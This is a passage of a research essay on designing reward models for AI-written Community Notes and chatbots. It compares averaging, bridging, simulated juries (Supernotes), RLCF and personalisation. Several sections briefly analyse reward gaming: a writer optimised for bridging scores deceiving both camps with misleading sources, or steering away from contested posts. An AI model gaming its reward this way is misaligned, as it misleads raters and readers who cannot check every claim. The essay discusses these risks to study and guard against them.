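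The same general risk applies to an AI note writer trained on ratings, because it would also be optimised for the approval of people who can't check everything. But the size of the effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment doesn't transfer to notes, because the judges there worked alone, whereas a note needs approval from people who usually disagree. Notes are also short and usually cite a source that raters can open.

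### Does bridging resist gaming better than averaging?

Bridging should resist tricks that appeal to one camp, such as slanting a note towards the left when most raters are on the left, but it offers no special protection against tricks that work on everyone, such as adding an official-looking source that doesn't support the note's claim.

| Version of the note | Left approving | Right approving | Average rating | Bridging score |
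|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slanted to the left | 70% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Misleading source added | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

(As in earlier examples, the bridging score is the average of the two camps' approval.)

Averaging rewards both political slant and a misleading source, while bridging rewards only the latter. This is a benefit, because slant is an easy way to please a lopsided crowd. But a writer optimised for the bridging score can then raise that score only by writing better notes or by deceiving both sides. Such deception may be harder to notice, because disagreement between the camps would no longer be a warning sign.

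None of the chatbot experiments used a bridging score as the reward, so they don't show which effect is larger. Researchers could train one copy of a model on average approval and another on a bridging score, then have fact-checkers count the errors in each copy's notes at several stages of training.

Bridging also gives AI writers a reason to avoid contested posts. Even accurate corrections to these posts often go unpublished, so an AI writer is more likely to keep a high daily limit if it corrects other posts.

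The Community Writer already selects posts in this way. Before drafting a note, it predicts whether the post will receive a published note, using information including the text, the number of views and the author's history with notes. It kept only 17.1% of the largest supply of posts. The full supply included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written published notes, but the posts it kept included only 55.8%. Miller and colleagues present this as a way to save raters' time, and many of the dropped posts probably had too few viewers to attract enough ratings. But if the model has also learned that notes on certain politicians' posts rarely succeed, it will tend to drop those posts too, even when they are false.

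## How should a reward model represent raters who disagree?

How a reward model should represent disagreement depends on whether people have to share the output. Everyone who opens a post sees the same note, so a reward for notes must combine conflicting judgements into one number. One promising method, which worked well in a small experiment, is to predict how various raters would judge a note and then combine the predictions by a stated rule. A chatbot can answer each person differently, so its reward model could use a separate score for each person, though a test from November 2026 found that personal scores predicted people's choices no better than a shared one.

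| Design | What it learns from | What it predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | Everyone's choices together | One number per output | Hides disagreement |
| A distribution of scores | Everyone's choices or ratings together | An average and a spread, or the chance of each verdict | Shows that people disagree, but not who |
| A score for each rater or group | Choices labelled by rater or group | A different number for each | Needs data on each, and doesn't settle shared decisions |
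| A simulated jury | Ratings labelled by rater | Each juror's verdict, then one number | Depends on the jurors and the voting rule |

### One pooled score

An ordinary reward model can predict the choices of people outside its training data moderately well. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled model predicted 64% of such choices correctly in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. Guessing would get 50%. The other 36% include random slips as well as differences in taste, so a better model couldn't predict all of them correctly.

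Pooling is also a kind of vote, although developers rarely choose the voting rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 72.5%, because everyone prefers B to C. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore gives B the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would score highest. A developer can change which answer scores highest by choosing which answers to show, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

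A pooled model can learn something about bridging if its labels already reflect it. Xing and colleagues trained models to predict a note's final status, which X's algorithm derives by bridging. But each note then has only one label, though it may have dozens of ratings, and notes that remain undecided because few people rated them have no usable label.

### A distribution of scores

A model can show that an answer is divisive by predicting a spread of scores as well as an average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three ways to do this: predicting a mean and a variance, predicting the chance of each rating category, and training several reward models and comparing their scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning.

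If the scores for A and B follow independent bell curves with means μ and standard deviations σ, the chance that a person prefers A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. A lead of 0.3 with a combined spread of 1 predicts that 62% will choose A. So does a lead of 3 with a combined spread of 10. Choices between pairs therefore don't reveal how large the spreads are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this by adding coarse labels of each answer's quality. It also notes that an earlier bell-curve model from 2025 performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

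Developers could use the spread of ratings to make a chatbot avoid divisive answers, but they couldn't use it for bridging. A note that everyone on the left approves and everyone on the right rejects can have the same 50–50 split as one that half of each side approves. To distinguish the two, a model needs data on who gave each rating.

### A score for each person

Two public datasets keep the information needed to model each person's preferences between AI answers. For PRISM, researchers asked 1,500 participants from 75 countries about value-laden subjects. Community Alignment covers about 15,000 people in five countries. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that PRISM participants score answers from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment participants pick the best of four. The answers in Community Alignment all come from a single language model, but they are sampled to include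 different stances.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used both datasets to test whether personal scores help. Their model gives person *u* the score

e · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here *e* is a numerical summary of the prompt and answer, and *V* contains a few directions along which answers can be better or worse. Everyone shares the weights *w̄*, and *δ_u* is how far person *u*'s weights differ from them. Setting every *δ_u* to zero leaves one shared score, so comparing the two versions shows what the personal adjustments add.

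| Data | Correct with a shared direction | Correct with each person's own |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people with built-in disagreements | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with an artificial disagreement added | 57% | 88% |
| Community Alignment, unaltered | About 67% | About 67% |

In Community Alignment, the shared score was about three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, but adding the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The personal part didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. It had no reliable benefit in PRISM either.

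The first two rows show that the method can find strong personal preferences, but they don't show that real people all want the same thing. The artificial disagreement was large, and the method might miss subtler disagreement. The numerical summaries came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, so they may have lost some features that people disagree about. Some ratings are also too inconsistent for any model to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart.

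Earlier results were much more encouraging. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed a low-rank reward model, so called because it represents many people with a few shared scores:

personal score = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B.

The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. If R₁ rewarded brevity and R₂ rewarded detail, someone with a weight of 0.8 on R₁ and 0.2 on R₂ would usually prefer the shorter answer. For a new user, the model keeps the shared scores and estimates only the weights. Bose and colleagues reported that this worked better for new users than earlier methods did.

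Eldagla and colleagues then found a bug in LoRe's released code. It stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, roughly the same as the pretrained reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues report that correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected the published figures.

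Scores for groups need less data than scores for individuals, but Bose and colleagues warn that categories such as age or personality can hide differences within each group. Grouping people by past ratings, as Community Notes does, avoids choosing the categories in advance.

### How Supernotes simulates a jury

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, predicted individual ratings to solve a practical problem. On about nine in ten posts with a proposed note, X had published none of the notes, although some contained useful facts. A Supernote combines those facts in one new note that raters on different sides should accept. The system produces it in four steps:

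1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the post and various subsets of its undecided notes, and writes 100 drafts.
2. A second model predicts how each member of a randomly chosen jury of past raters would judge each draft.
3. The Community Notes formula turns those verdicts into a predicted note intercept.
4. Filters remove drafts that are argumentative, speculative or too long, or that contain new or broken links. The system then picks the draft with the highest intercept.

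The second model, a rater model, takes 512 numbers that represent the post, 512 that represent the note, and two that represent the rater (their intercept and viewpoint factor). A neural network turns these 1,026 numbers into the probabilities that the rater will choose Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. De and colleagues used 2.1 million ratings of English notes, training on the oldest 80% and keeping the newest 10% for the final test. The network's AUC was 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

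The system then draws a verdict at random according to those probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. If each of 100 jurors has a 60% chance of marking a draft Helpful, taking the most likely verdict would produce 100 Helpful ratings, while drawing at random would produce about 60. In De and colleagues' tests, drawing at random reduced the average error in the note's score from 0.16 to 0.09.

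To score a draft, the system keeps the jurors' positions fixed and finds the note intercept and note factor that minimize the Community Notes model's squared errors.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also predicts the verdicts of individual jurors. De and colleagues use the note intercept because it discounts one-sided approval. They describe averaging the predicted verdicts as a simple alternative.

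When tested on existing notes for posts from the test period, the jury also identified the highest-scoring note 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. The figure was 76% for posts with two notes and 49% for posts with more than three. Choosing among 100 drafts is harder still, and many of those drafts will be similar.

### Did people prefer the Supernotes?

De and colleagues recruited 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right. Each compared a Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts, without knowing which was which.

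| Measure | Best existing note | Supernote |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Note intercept | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Chosen as more helpful | 24.8% | 75.2% |

Participants also gave Supernotes better marks for sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone. Some of this advantage could come from combining several notes, so De and colleagues ran another experiment with 20 people and 40 posts. These participants compared each Supernote with a randomly chosen draft from the same system and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. Selecting a draft therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the jury's contribution from that of the filters, or test whether bridging chose better drafts than averaging the jurors' ratings would have.

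The average Supernote had an intercept of 0.32, below the 0.40 needed for publication. De and colleagues had included only posts where the jury predicted that the Supernote would exceed 0.40. The shortfall may mean the jury's predictions were too high, which is likely when a system picks the highest of 100 uncertain predictions. But each Supernote had only about five ratings, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with so few ratings towards zero.

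The results apply to posts where the system predicted it would do well, and to people who were paid to judge the notes they were given. De and colleagues didn't check whether the Supernotes were accurate. The filters made sure that each link worked and came from an earlier note, but not that the linked page supported the claim.

### Turning the jury's score into a reward

Supernotes uses its jury to choose among finished drafts. Li and colleagues propose using a similar prediction to train the writer, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). For each note that the writer drafts, the system would:

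1. predict how several kinds of rater would judge it;
2. calculate the note intercept expected from those ratings; and
3. use that intercept as the reward, adjusting the writer so that high-scoring notes become more likely.

Suppose the rater model predicts ratings for raters on the left (−1), in the centre (0) and on the right (+1). All are equally lenient, and the global mean is 0.2.

| Draft | Left | Centre | Right | Average for a jury of 8 left, 1 centre, 1 right | Expected note intercept |
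|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Broadly acceptable | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The one-sided draft's ratings fall by 0.3 for each step to the right. The formula attributes that slope to viewpoint, which leaves 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40 as the intercept. Training on the average would teach the writer to please the left, while training on the intercept would favour the broadly acceptable draft. (The example ignores the algorithm's penalties.)

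Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or research approach, because a writer that only maximises the intercept could become bland. They don't say how large this bonus should be. If it were too large, the writer could get more reward for unusual notes than for helpful ones.

### Has anyone trained a model this way?

No published study appears to have carried out all of RLCF's steps on Community Notes ratings. The closest known case is CN Grok, a model X trained on Community Notes data for its own AI writer. Miller and colleagues don't specify the reward used to train it or mention predictions for different kinds of rater, so X may have used RLCF, a pooled reward or another method.

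Another part of X's AI writer does distinguish raters by viewpoint. The model that decides whether to delete a finished note counts verdicts separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive viewpoint factors. But it uses ratings people have already given, and it doesn't train the writer.

Collaborative notes also use community feedback. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that Keith Coleman of X described them as a way to make models smarter by continuously learning from that feedback. Raters' suggestions can change the next version of a note without changing the model that wrote it, so the feature isn't evidence of RLCF. Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes in a later study by De and colleagues reached Helpful status, but the notes had a median of five raters, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well RLCF would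 work.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the name RLCF for a different method in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained one model to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, then used its judgements to reward another model for research ideas. The accuracy of the best prediction model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. But a citation count adds up everyone's attention, so this version of RLCF rewards popularity whether or not it bridges a disagreement.

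### Does the method transfer to AI preferences?

A simulated jury for chatbot answers would need many people to rate the same answers, and most preference datasets lack such data. Community Notes can place people on a viewpoint axis without analyzing any text, because many of them rate the same notes. Chuai and colleagues compared two raters only if both had rated at least five of the same notes. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people mostly judge answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment supplies the opening prompt only about 2% of the time. A model must therefore infer disagreement between two people from the wording of the different answers they rated, which is harder than observing them disagree about the same answer.

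Datasets also differ in how much they record about each person. The average rater in the filtered June 2026 notes data had 199 ratings, whereas *PEBS* used about 19 comparisons per person from PRISM. But more data alone may not be enough. The people Eldagla and colleagues studied in Community Alignment had a median of 225 comparisons, and personal scores still didn't help.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings, using 46 datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. The algorithms made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others, but not significantly larger ones for people who had given fewer ratings. The larger errors for dissenters are a problem for a simulated jury, which is meant to represent them. However, careless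 raters also disagree with others more often, and no algorithm can predict random answers, so the larger errors may partly reflect noise rather than neglected minority views.

A single accuracy figure for the whole crowd can hide such failures. For instance, De and colleagues' AUC of 0.85 doesn't show whether the rater model performed equally well for each political camp. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether a model reproduces how often pairs of people disagree and whether they disagree consistently across items.

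New raters need a starting position. When Eldagla and colleagues adapted their model to new people using five comparisons each, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared score. With more comparisons, the difference disappeared. Freedman cites a 2025 study in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. Choosing informative questions may help. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives new users the pairs with the highest model uncertainty, and De and colleagues estimated their participants' positions from their ratings of ten highly divisive notes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a range of plausible weights for a new person instead of a single set.

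A jury can also become outdated as opinions change. Freedman proposes keeping only the jurors recruited in the last *ω* periods. If the population's preferences move by at most *δ* per period, old jurors add an error of at most (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2. Keeping jurors for ten periods instead of five raises this limit from 2*δ* to 4.5*δ*, but doubles the number of jurors, which reduces sampling error.

Finally, developers must choose how many dimensions of disagreement to model. With one dimension, LoRe nearly matched the pretrained reward model, but it did worse as Eldagla and colleagues added more, because it memorised its training data. However, a model with too few dimensions can represent people who disagree as if they were alike. Supernotes gives each juror one viewpoint factor, so it can't represent the second axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found in the note ratings. Developers can use hidden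 ratings to test whether another dimension improves predictions, but not to decide whether bridging should require agreement along it.

### Averaging, bridging or personalisation?

Suppose a chatbot can give a short, medium or detailed answer. Of its users, 70% prefer short answers and 30% prefer detail.

| Answer | Approval among the 70% | Approval among the 30% | Average approval | Bridging score |
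|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 20% | 69% | 55% |
| Medium | 70% | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| Detailed | 20% | 90% | 41% | 55% |

Averaging selects the short answer. Bridging, defined here as the mean of the two groups' approval rates, selects the medium answer, which lowers overall approval by two points but triples approval in the smaller group. Personalisation gives each group its favourite answer and reaches 90% approval.

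Averaging counts everyone equally and doesn't require knowing who gave which rating, so it is simple and protects privacy. It works well when most disagreement is random. But it can override the same minority every time, and its result depends on whom the developer recruits. If 70% of annotators but only half of users preferred short answers, a chatbot trained on the average would still favor short answers.

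Bridging suits outputs that people with opposing views must share, such as a published note or a summary of a public debate. It stops the larger camp from winning just because it is larger. However, it also lets a small group block something that most people find useful, even if the group's objection is weak. Developers must also decide which divisions matter. For example, bridging makes little sense between users who like short answers and users who like detailed ones, because each user could get the kind they prefer.

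Personalisation is therefore better in principle for private matters of taste, but it needs enough data to learn what each person wants. Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that current datasets and methods may not be adequate for this. Letting users set the answer length would avoid much of the problem. Personalisation can also go wrong when people want a chatbot to confirm a false belief.

If developers use a jury, they still have to choose a voting rule. Freedman tested four rules on 30-member juries of simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral values she had set by hand. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually produced the same winner. With a mixed jury, the most frequent winner on two of the three questions depended on the rule. On the marriage question, for example, the Borda count produced a different winner from instant-runoff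 voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices. The simulation is too small to show which rule is best, but it shows that the rule can decide the outcome when jurors disagree.

Freedman also argues that a diverse jury is harder to exploit than a single reward model, because an output that takes advantage of one juror's weakness must still score well with the others. But a jury, like bridging, offers little protection against errors that persuade everyone.

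### Should agreement settle factual questions?

When evidence can settle a factual question, a reward model should follow the evidence rather than the raters' opinions. For example, the year a photograph was taken doesn't depend on what left-leaning or right-leaning raters think. Averaging ratings and rewarding agreement across groups (bridging) can both favour a false date if enough people believe it, and personalisation could give each side a different date.

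A note also involves questions that evidence can't fully settle, such as whether a joke needs a correction or whether the wording is fair, and agreement between opposing raters is useful for these. A reward model could therefore require accuracy and use bridging only to choose among accurate notes. As a step in this direction, De and colleagues suggest checking whether linked sources support a note's claims. This would catch some unsupported claims that the Supernotes filters could miss, although a source can itself be wrong.

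The main objection is that someone has to run the check. Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because a diverse community evaluates the notes, regardless of who writes them. If X or its AI could veto notes as inaccurate, people might trust the notes less, and the checker's own mistakes or biases would affect every note. Li and colleagues instead suggest having one AI criticise a note and another defend it, so that human raters see possible errors before they vote. This leaves the decision with the raters, who could still agree on something false.

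A developer could keep the accuracy check used in training separate from the decision to publish. Fact-checkers could judge a sample of the writer's drafts, and the developer could withhold the reward from drafts with clear errors. Raters on X would still decide which of the writer's notes to publish. The same division would work for a chatbot. Evidence would determine the safe dose of a medicine, while the length of the explanation would depend on the user's preferences.
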